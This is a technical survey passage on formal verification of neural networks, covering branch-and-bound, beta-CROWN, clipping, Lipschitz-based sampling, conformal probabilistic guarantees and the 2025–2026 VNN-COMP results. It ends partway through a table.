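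They recommend multi-neuron relaxations for methods that split problems into cases, and write that all existing methods of this kind use single-neuron relaxations. However, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) had already combined multi-neuron relaxations with case splitting.

### Branch and bound, step by step

MILP solvers already use branch and bound on their binary variables. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers are also special cases of it. To find the greatest value of an output:

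1. Compute an upper bound for the whole problem. Also run the network on a promising input, such as one where the relaxed output is greatest, to get a value that really occurs.
2. Pick an open case and split it in two.
3. Bound each new case, and run the network on a promising input from it.
4. Drop every case whose upper bound is no higher than the best value found so far.
5. Stop if no cases remain, or if the highest remaining bound is close enough to the best value. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

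The split can cut the input region into smaller boxes, or it can fix the sign of one unit's input, so that the unit is active in one case and inactive in the other.

The triangle relaxation gives an initial upper bound of 4 on y1, while the actual value of y1 at the input (1, 0) is 3. The search then splits h1. If h1 is active, it equals x1 + x2, and the triangle for h2 gives y1 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2, which is still 4 at (1, 1). If h1 is inactive, the upper bound is 3, no higher than the value already found, so the search can drop that case. It only has to split h2 when h1 is active.

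| Case | Upper bound on y1 |
|---|---|
| Whole square | 4 |
| h1 active | 4 |
| h1 inactive | 3 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 3 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 3 |

No remaining case can exceed 3, so 3 is the maximum.

This method is complete for ReLU networks because each split fixes one unit as active or inactive, and an LP is exact once every unit is fixed. With n units left to fix, there are at most 2^n final cases.

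The search usually needs far fewer, partly because one split can decide other units. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how solvers recompute the limits after each split to find these units. For example, on the box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, h1 can be inactive only if x2 ≤ −0.5. Then x1 − x2 is at least 1, so h2 must be active.

### Choosing the next unit

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search. Some splits may be useless. For example, h1 cancels out of the margin y1 − y2, so splitting h1 can never improve a bound on the margin.

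In a large network, computing bounds for every possible split to find the best one takes too long. The BaBSR rule instead scores each undecided unit by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), the estimate comes from a fast approximation of the bounding method. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes actual bounds for BaBSR's top few candidates and picks the split that gives the best bound.

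Other methods learn which split to make. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trains a second neural network to imitate the slow but thorough method, and *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning. Marabou's own rule, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), estimates how much each ReLU contributes to the remaining violations of the network's constraints. A poor choice slows verification but never makes the answer wrong, since every split covers all the inputs.

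### Split constraints in bound propagation

An LP solver can handle a split by adding an inequality such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation can't use this inequality, so although it replaces h1 by z1, it still computes bounds over the whole square. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this limitation to bounding each unit independently.

The loss can be large. Before any split, linear bounds with slope 0 give y1 ≥ 1, the exact minimum. With h1 active, we have y1 = x1 + x2 + h2 + 1, and h2 ≥ 0 gives

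y1 ≥ x1 + x2 + 1.

On the whole square, the right-hand side can be as low as −1, so splitting has made the bound worse. It reaches −1 at (−1, −1), where h1 is inactive.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the case where z1 ≥ 0, subtracting β·z1 can only lower a quantity, so

y1 ≥ (1 − β)(x1 + x2) + 1.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −1 for β = 0, 0 for β = 0.5, and 1 for β = 1, and the last of these bounds is exact. In a deeper network, β-CROWN adds such a term whenever the backward calculation passes a split unit. It then improves the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the steps can stop early. If the limits on the hidden units are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the LP.

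The multipliers can also be used to detect cases that contain no inputs. On the box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, both units are undecided, but they can't both be inactive because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 1. Ordinary bound propagation would report y1 = 1 for this impossible case, so it could never prove the true minimum of 2, even after splitting both units. With a multiplier β for each unit, the lower bound becomes 1 + 2β·x1, which is at least 1 + β. This grows without limit as β increases, which proves that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues show that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is complete, whereas plain CROWN with splitting needs an LP solver to detect such cases.

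They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table shows averages for one of the networks.

| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Time | Branches | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| LP | Learned | 1,795 s | 565 | 33% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

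With BaBSR as the splitting rule for both, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as the LP method in a tenth of the time. The LP times come from earlier papers and different hardware, and β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor, but these differences hardly explain a gap of that size. Replacing BaBSR with FSB then cut the number of branches by more than half.

Wang and colleagues also compared β-CROWN with methods that don't split. They stopped its search early, which still gives a valid bound. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN proved 15.8% of the images safe and the best multi-neuron method proved 59.8%. β-CROWN proved 72.7%, close to the upper limit of 73.2% set by successful attacks. It took 7 seconds per image on average, compared with 42 for the multi-neuron method.

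### When to split the inputs instead

Cutting the square along x1 = 0 lowers the triangle bound on y1 from 4 to 2.33 in the left half and 3.67 in the right half. Some input gives y1 = 3, which is above the left half's bound, so the search can drop the left half and keep cutting the right.

Most of the small boxes soon contain no undecided units, but the boxes at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) always contain some. In a corner box with sides of length s, the bound is 3 + s/2, so input splitting with triangles can prove any bound above 3, but never exactly 3. Repeatedly halving the remaining strip along x1 and dropping the left part gets within 0.001 of 3 after eleven cuts in total. Splitting the units gave exactly 3 after two splits.

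Input splitting is usually the better choice when there are few inputs, as in many controllers. A smaller box tightens the bounds on all the units at once, and this works for tanh as well as ReLU. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), each case is also still a simple box, so the bounding method needs no extra constraints. Halving every input gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2^784 for one that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Bunel and colleagues found that rules for splitting inputs are too slow or ineffective on convolutional networks with many inputs, and developed BaBSR for such networks. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA splits both together.

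Test runs can show which boxes need splitting. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, run the network on sample inputs and record the range of the outputs. If the interval bounds for a box lie inside this range, the box cannot widen the final answer, so it needs no splitting. Suppose samples of y1 include 1 and 3. Interval bounds give [1, 3] on the left half of the square, so that half needs no further splitting. They give [1, 5] on the right half, so that half does.

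On a network that predicts a robot arm's position from two joint angles, splitting guided by 1,000 sample runs needed 397 boxes and took 0.14 seconds. Splitting the region evenly needed 16,384 boxes and took 4.43 seconds to give the same output range. The samples only guide the splitting, so a bad sample cannot make the enclosure miss an output. However, the printed pseudocode contains a slip. It removes a box from the list before checking its size, and if the box is too small to split, the algorithm stops without adding that box's outputs to the result.

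### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2, that removes false solutions of a relaxation but no true ones. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation and can take them from a MILP solver. BICCOS derives them from cases that the search has ruled out. For example, let a1 and a2 be 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. If the search has ruled out the case where the first unit is active and the second is inactive, BICCOS can add a1 ≤ a2 everywhere else.

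*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) cuts away parts of the input region using inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. Suppose we want to prove that y1 ≤ 3.5 on the square. The first bound, y1 ≤ x1 + 3, proves this wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 remains. On this strip the units' limits are −0.5 and 2, and the triangles give y1 ≤ 3.4, which completes the proof without any splitting.

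This version, relaxed clipping, replaces the remaining inputs by the smallest box that contains them. That box may be no smaller than before. For example, the inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 still touch all four sides of the square. Complete clipping keeps the inequality and uses it to tighten the limits on hidden units. With one inequality, the method can find the best multiplier exactly by sorting candidate values. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while an LP solver took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

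Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three sets of problems where the tool splits the inputs. Each cell gives the total number of subproblems and the total time.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
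| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems in the first set but reduced the time by only about a quarter. In the third set, it more than halved the number of subproblems but took much longer than running without clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, possibly on other hardware, so it is safer to compare the subproblem counts than the times.

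On harder problems, the savings can determine whether the search finishes. For one stability proof for a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

Cutting planes and clipping also work together when the search splits units. The next table gives the number of properties proved on four sets of image classifiers. The last column excludes properties already known to be false.

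| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cutting planes helped more on oval22, and clipping helped more on the two sets with the largest networks. Even with both, 37 of the cifar100 properties remained undecided.

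## What can be concluded from sampled outputs?

The range of the sampled outputs lies inside the true output range. The samples can also be used to compute bounds that hold for every input, given a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, or bounds that hold for most inputs, given a probability distribution over them.

### Ranges from the inside

The three test inputs in the first section gave y1 = 2, 2 and 1, so the true range of y1 on the square must contain [1, 2]. More samples can widen this inner range but never shrink it.

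Together with the linear bound y1 ≤ 4, these samples show that the maximum of y1 is between 2 and 4. Sampling a better input, such as (1, 0), raises the lower bound to 3, but sampling alone cannot reduce the upper bound.

### The sawtooth bound

DeepGO, the tool by Ruan and colleagues, gets both figures from samples by assuming a Lipschitz constant K. Suppose that only one input x varies, from a to b, and write w(x) for the output. If w changes by at most K times the change in x, then a sample at y gives

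w(x) ≥ w(y) − K·|x − y|

for every x. The right-hand side is an upside-down V with its tip at the sample. With several samples, the highest V at each x is the best lower bound there, and together they form a sawtooth that never rises above w. Between neighboring samples at a and b, the lines meet at

x = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K),

where their height is

(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

The lowest of these meeting points is a lower bound on the minimum of w, and the lowest output seen so far is an upper bound. DeepGO takes its next sample at the lowest point of the sawtooth, which splits that tooth into two shallower ones. It stops when the two bounds differ by no more than a tolerance ε. To find a maximum, it minimizes −w.

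When x2 = 0, the small network computes y1 = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1). Its slope is never more than 2, so K = 2.5 is a valid Lipschitz constant. Running the network at the two ends gives y1 = 1 at x1 = −1 and y1 = 3 at x1 = 1. The lines that descend inward from these points with slopes of −2.5 and 2.5 meet at x1 = −0.4, at a height of −0.5. The network's output at −0.4 is 1, and drawing the same lines from this new point gives a lower bound of 0.25 on each side of it. The true minimum is 1, and the three runs show that it is between 0.25 and 1.

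| Runs of the network | Lower bound on the minimum | Lowest output seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.813 | 1 |
| 17 | 0.906 | 1 |
| 31 | 0.953 | 1 |

The search finds the minimum on its first run and uses the other 30 to prove, to a tolerance of 0.05, that no output is lower. It needs this many because the left half of the slice is flat. On a flat stretch, the sawtooth dips K·s/2 below the output between samples a distance s apart, so a flat stretch of length d at the minimum takes about K·d/(2ε) runs. Finding the maximum takes only five runs, which give a bound of 3.015, because y1 rises steeply toward its maximum and the search can soon rule out the teeth elsewhere.

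### Several inputs

For more than one input, DeepGO nests the searches. With two inputs, it treats

φ(x1) = the minimum of w(x1, x2) over x2

as a function of x1 alone and applies the sawtooth method to it. But φ is not available directly. Each value of φ takes a complete search over x2, with x1 held fixed. A third input adds another search inside that one, and so on.

If each search needs 31 runs, varying two inputs takes 31², or 961 runs, and varying eight takes 31⁸, or about 850 billion. Errors add up across the levels, so each level needs a smaller tolerance than the final answer. Ruan and colleagues reduce the work by keeping all the one-dimensional searches open at once and always continuing the most promising one. This saves runs, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Huang and colleagues note that the number of inputs being varied limits the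 method.

The number of runs doesn't depend directly on the number of units, because the method only runs the network and doesn't examine its internal structure. For the same reason, it can handle sigmoid, max pooling and softmax layers. A larger network still takes longer to run, and it may have a larger Lipschitz constant, which would require more runs.

In 2018, Ruan and colleagues published timings for six networks, each with one output and two inputs that ranged from 0 to 10. The tolerance was 0.01.

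| Hidden layers | Units | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 838 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 478 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 588 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was on average 36 times faster than SHERLOCK. Nearly all of that speedup comes from the last two networks. On the first four, DeepGO was about twice as fast in total. The comparison is also rough. DeepGO ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, while the times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from Dutta and colleagues' paper, which used a 23-core workstation with 63 GB. Ruan and colleagues trained their own networks on the same data, so the weights probably differ too. The faster machine should have favored SHERLOCK and Reluplex, which makes DeepGO's result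 more impressive. But the networks had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for a method whose running time grows with the number of inputs. Because the tests used tiny networks and old tools, they provide little evidence about verifiers in use now.

### Estimating the constant during the search

Everything above depends on K being large enough. A K that is too large only wastes runs, but if it is too small the sawtooth can rise above the output and the bound can be false. DeepGO can estimate K as it goes, using

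K = η · (the steepest slope between neighboring samples),

where η is a safety factor greater than 1. The trouble is that the steepest slope is itself an extreme value. Samples give a lower bound on it, for the same reason that sampled outputs give only a lower bound on the greatest output.

On the slice where x2 = 0, the slope between the two ends is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With η = 1.1, the estimate is K = 1.1, although the true slope on the right half is 2. At x1 = 0, the line from the right end has height 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, but y1 is 1 there, so the sawtooth is not a lower bound on the function. Its lowest point, 0.9, is below the true minimum only because the function reaches that minimum at the left end of the slice.

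The search fails on the other slice through the center. Where x1 = 0, y1 = 1 + |x2|, which is 2 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The slope between the ends is zero, so the estimated K is zero whatever η is. The rule then gives 2 as both the lower and the upper bound, and the search stops with a minimum of 2. The search can also fail without perfect symmetry. If x2 runs from −1 to 0.8, the ends give 2 and 1.8, the estimate is K = 0.12, and the lower bound is 1.79. That is within 0.05 of the lowest output seen, so the search stops with a minimum of 1.8, although the true minimum is still 1. Starting with more samples makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a narrow dip can always fit between them.

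Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate doesn't affect convergence, because it will exceed the true constant as the number of samples goes to infinity. I don't think this argument restores the guarantee, for two reasons.

 

The search stops after finitely many samples, and the stopping rule uses the estimate, so an estimate that is too small can end the search before any sample corrects it. The limit argument also assumes that the samples eventually fill the whole interval, which they need not do. In the search for the maximum of y1 above, the teeth on the left soon fall below 3, and the method never samples there again. This is harmless if K is valid, because the maximum cannot be on the left, but if K is estimated, the steepest slope may be in the part that the search no longer samples.

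This affects some of the published results. According to their released code, Ruan and colleagues set K in advance for the timings but estimated it during the search for the MNIST confidence ranges. The image they found that lowers a confidence to 1.8% shows that the confidence can fall that far, even if the estimate of K is wrong. But their claim that a network is guaranteed safe on a group of pixels depends on that estimate, which nobody has shown to be large enough. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule for K, so the same doubt applies to it.

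### Proven Lipschitz constants

The remedy is to compute an upper bound on K from the weights. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) points out that a loose bound is easy to compute, but a tighter one makes the search faster.

The easiest method bounds K by multiplying one constant per layer. ReLU never increases a distance, so under Euclidean distance a layer's constant is at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For y1 in the small network, this factor is √2 in both layers, so K is at most 2, which is its exact value. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes power iteration as the standard way to find these factors. Power iteration repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector until the vector settles in the direction of greatest stretch. Stopping early gives a value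 that is slightly too low, so a proof needs a margin for this error.

Bounding a confidence also requires a Lipschitz constant for softmax. The formula in Ruan and colleagues' paper mistakenly uses logits in place of confidences, so it gives a value near zero when all the logits are near zero. The correct slope of a confidence p is p(1 − p) with respect to its own logit and −pq with respect to another class's logit, where q is that class's confidence. Both slopes are at most 1/4 in absolute value.

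For a network made of linear pieces, the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length on any piece, or the largest matrix norm if there are several outputs. In the small network, the gradients of y1 on the four triangles are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), with lengths 2, 1.41, 1.41 and 0. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) finds this maximum by branch and bound, without listing every piece. Each undecided ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, which limits each entry of the gradient. For y1, the entries lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so the length is at most √5, about 2.24. Splitting on the undecided units lowers this bound to 2. Gradients at random points are useful here as lower bounds on the maximum.

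The next table lists some of Splittgerber's results for small networks trained on tabular data, with no limits on the inputs. LipSDP is a widely used semidefinite program for bounding K. MaxMin is an activation function that sorts units in pairs.

| Data and hidden layers | Activation | Product of layers | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 units | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
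| Abalone, 16 and 16 units | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine, 24 and 24 units | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing, 20, 16 and 8 units | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 39,283 s |

The product is 1.3 to 2.9 times too large in these cases. In the last row, LipSDP's "upper bound" is below the true constant because the solver had not converged properly. Using this value in the sawtooth method would cause the same problem as using an estimate. The exact method took almost 11 hours on the bike-sharing network, which has 44 hidden units, and did not finish within 12 hours on a ReLU version of the wine network.

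Restricting the inputs reduces both the time and the constant. For the wine network in the table, limiting each input to between −0.1 and 0.1 lowered the constant from 4.23 to 3.32 and the time to 5.1 seconds.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes upper bounds on Lipschitz constants over a ball of inputs, rather than exact constants. It goes through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies each unit's constant by the ball's radius to bound how far that unit's input can move from its value at the center. This bound limits the possible slopes of the unit's activation function, and the narrower range of slopes gives better constants for the next layer. The running time grows only linearly with the number of layers.

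For deep networks, a constant that holds only in a small region can be far lower than one that holds everywhere. On a test network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of the layers' constants was about 3 × 10¹⁰. With that product as K and a tolerance of 0.05, the sawtooth method could need about 600 billion runs on a single flat line of length 2. The gradient at the center of the ball had length 0.0015, and no valid constant for the ball can be lower than that. As the ball shrank, Xu and Sivaranjani's most accurate bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and for the smallest balls it approached the length of the gradient at the center.

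With a Lipschitz constant this tight, one sample can be enough to bound the outputs on a whole region. If K is a Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius r around c, every output on the ball is within K·r of the output at c. For example, the ball of radius 0.25 around (−0.5, 0) lies in the left triangle, where the local constant for y1 is 0, so y1 = 1 everywhere on the ball. The global constant of 2 would only show that y1 lies in [0.5, 1.5].

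The same reasoning gives a distance that an input can move without changing its label. If the winning logit leads by m and the logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, that distance is m/(√2·L), as long as L is valid over that distance. The √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two logits. On an MNIST network trained to have small gradients, Xu and Sivaranjani found that local Lipschitz constants gave distances 6.14 times as large, on average, as the product of the layers' constants did.

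### Guarantees for most inputs

Statistical methods need no Lipschitz constant. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over the input region, draws inputs from it independently, and makes a claim about further inputs drawn the same way.

The simplest version uses the highest of m sampled outputs as an upper limit. Consider the level that only 0.1% of inputs exceed. The highest sample falls below this level only if all m draws do, which has probability 0.999^m. With 6,905 draws, that probability is just under 0.1%. We can then be 99.9% sure that at least 99.9% of inputs give an output no higher than the highest one sampled. The first percentage concerns the luck of the draw, and the second, called the coverage, concerns the inputs. (Statisticians call the first one the confidence, but it has nothing to do with softmax.)

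Neither figure depends on the size of the network or the number of inputs. 6,905 runs are enough for two inputs or two million.

Conformal prediction extends this idea to many outputs at once. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the tool NNV, describes the steps:

1. Use one set of sampled inputs to choose a center for the outputs and a typical spread for each output.
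2. Draw m new inputs and run the network on them. Give each result a score, which is its largest distance from the center in any output, measured in units of that output's spread.
3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top as the threshold.
4. Return the box of all outputs whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Each score is a maximum over all the outputs, so the guarantee covers them jointly. If each output had a separate guarantee, their chances of failure would add up and weaken the combined guarantee. This matters for networks that label every pixel of an image, one of which has 720 × 960 × 12 outputs, or about 8.3 million.

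The examples in the documentation use the second-highest score as the threshold. The coverage is then below 99.9% only if at most one draw exceeds the 0.1% level, which has probability

0.999^m + m · 0.001 · 0.999^(m−1).

The smallest m that brings this below 0.1% is 9,230. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses that number of samples in its experiments and reports the same two percentages.

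A box can fit the outputs poorly, so NNV can also train a small ReLU network g to approximate the original network f. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* introduced this method, which encloses the outputs of g with star sets, uses conformal prediction to find a box for the error f − g, and adds the two sets. The errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box is smaller too. But g is hard to train when many pixels vary, and computing its star sets can exhaust the available memory. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid the training by building the approximation from the convex hull of a cloud of sampled outputs.

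Tumlin and colleagues tested the version that uses a trained imitation on TinyYOLO, an object detector. They picked three of its 72 benchmark properties at random, and NNV classified all three as holding, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. They state that the computed set may omit the outputs of some inputs. This set is therefore not an enclosure in the sense used so far.

### How rare extremes escape

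An output limit that holds for 99.9% of inputs can still leave out the inputs that matter most. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the square, 0.1% of them give y1 above 2.996, so the limit with 99.9% coverage is almost exact. For the margin y1 − y2, that limit is 4.82, although the true maximum is 5. The limit is less accurate for the margin because the margin reaches its maximum only at one corner of the square, while y1 reaches its maximum along a whole edge.

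Corners become much harder to hit as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network adds up 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, which two ReLU units can do. Its greatest output is 784. Random inputs mostly cancel out, so their sums have a standard deviation of only about 16, and the second-highest of 9,230 sums is typically a little under 60. The statistical guarantee is true, since far more than 99.9% of random inputs stay below that limit, but a single gradient step would find the input that gives 784. A linear imitation of this network would also reveal the maximum, because its star set includes the corners. The imitation helps only to the extent that it is accurate at unsampled inputs, and the guarantee doesn't cover its accuracy there.

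A property such as "the label never changes" fails if even one input in a billion changes the label. A statement of 99.9% coverage can therefore be correct while the property is certainly false, so it does not mean that the property has a 99.9% chance of holding. The inputs left out may also be spread unevenly. DEEL's *Theory overview*, an introduction to conformal methods, warns that coverage is an average and is likely to fall short of the target in some regions and exceed it in others.

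The choice of distribution matters for the same reason. VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* explains that the user specifies it in NNV. Drawing pixel changes at random may be a fair model of sensor noise, in which case the guarantee is useful, but it is a poor model of an attacker, who picks the worst change.

Randomized smoothing, another statistical method, adds random noise to the input and bases its answer on many noisy runs. VeriVITAL notes that the method's guarantees cover the worst input in a ball but apply to the noisy version of the network, not the original.

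NNV's team acknowledges in Kaulen and colleagues' report that the conformal method gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's scoring rules only partly discourage its use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one. A team trying only to maximize its expected score should therefore answer "holds" whenever it is more than 93.75% sure.

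## How large a problem can current tools solve?

Current tools can answer most yes-or-no questions about networks in which only a few inputs vary, even if the network has tens of millions of parameters (weights and biases). They still fail on many image classifiers in which every pixel may change, including transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters. The main evidence comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organizers presented the latest results on July 24, 2026.

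### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

A competition question, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a group of related instances. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with a graphics processor or one with more processor cores. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. A negative total counts as zero.

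The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, so Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and eleven teams entered 13 tools. Seven of the nine extended benchmarks from 2025 moved to the regular track, so scores from the two years are not comparable. The table gives the regular-track results that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026. The track had 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400 points.

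| Tool | Score, 2026 | Instances solved, 2026 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 4 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
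| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN won both years and solved 94% of the regular instances in 2026. Vibecheck was new and solved 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines known methods, such as zonotopes, star sets, MILP and adjustable linear bounds, with a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It received no penalties.

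Penalties decided some of the other rankings. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 penalized answers reduced its score there to zero. Without its penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth. The organizers also penalize claimed violations that lack a valid counterexample, so a tool can be penalized even when it judged the property correctly. Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

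### Small controllers and large image networks

The next table compares the winner with third-placed PyRAT on nine of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% | 91.7% |
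| Stability of a quadrotor controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |
| Two-level lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
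| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 35.0% |

The best tools can handle the small control networks. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on an ACAS Xu instance, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. But a tiny network can still be hard for most tools. On the quadrotor benchmark, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, and PyRAT's eight correct answers were all counterexamples.

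The image benchmarks leave out easy cases, so their percentages don't measure the chance of success on an ordinary image. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the last three benchmarks in the table, removed images that a basic version of CROWN could handle. For the transformers, the team also removed images for which PGD, the gradient attack, found a counterexample.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, ran a broader test for another benchmark, which uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and it left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided. Kaulen then picked 60 instances on the same networks for the competition, including 18 that had timed out in this test. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60. The lower rate is mostly due to the choice of instances.

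The shares of instances solved also include both proofs and counterexamples, and counterexamples are often much easier to find. On a benchmark proposed by the CORA team, α,β-CROWN solved 152 of 180 instances, but 127 of those answers were counterexamples. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to −1 and 1 in most layers, it found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

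Kaulen entered SuperSimple to measure how well basic methods perform. It runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the regular instances, including 149 of 150 on a malware benchmark. SuperSimple found 85% of the violated properties that α,β-CROWN found, but proved only 27% as many properties as α,β-CROWN did.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances on the transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This benchmark can't establish whether ACT's result is a real advance, because it contains few known violations, if any, and a tool that always answered "holds" could score nearly full marks. ACT also solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and received ten penalties elsewhere, so its result on the transformers needs independent confirmation.

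### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the VGG16 network, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. These benchmarks differ in many other ways, so Kaulen's six classifiers are a better test of size alone. They consist of a standard and a wider network for each of three combinations of dataset and pixel change.

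| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
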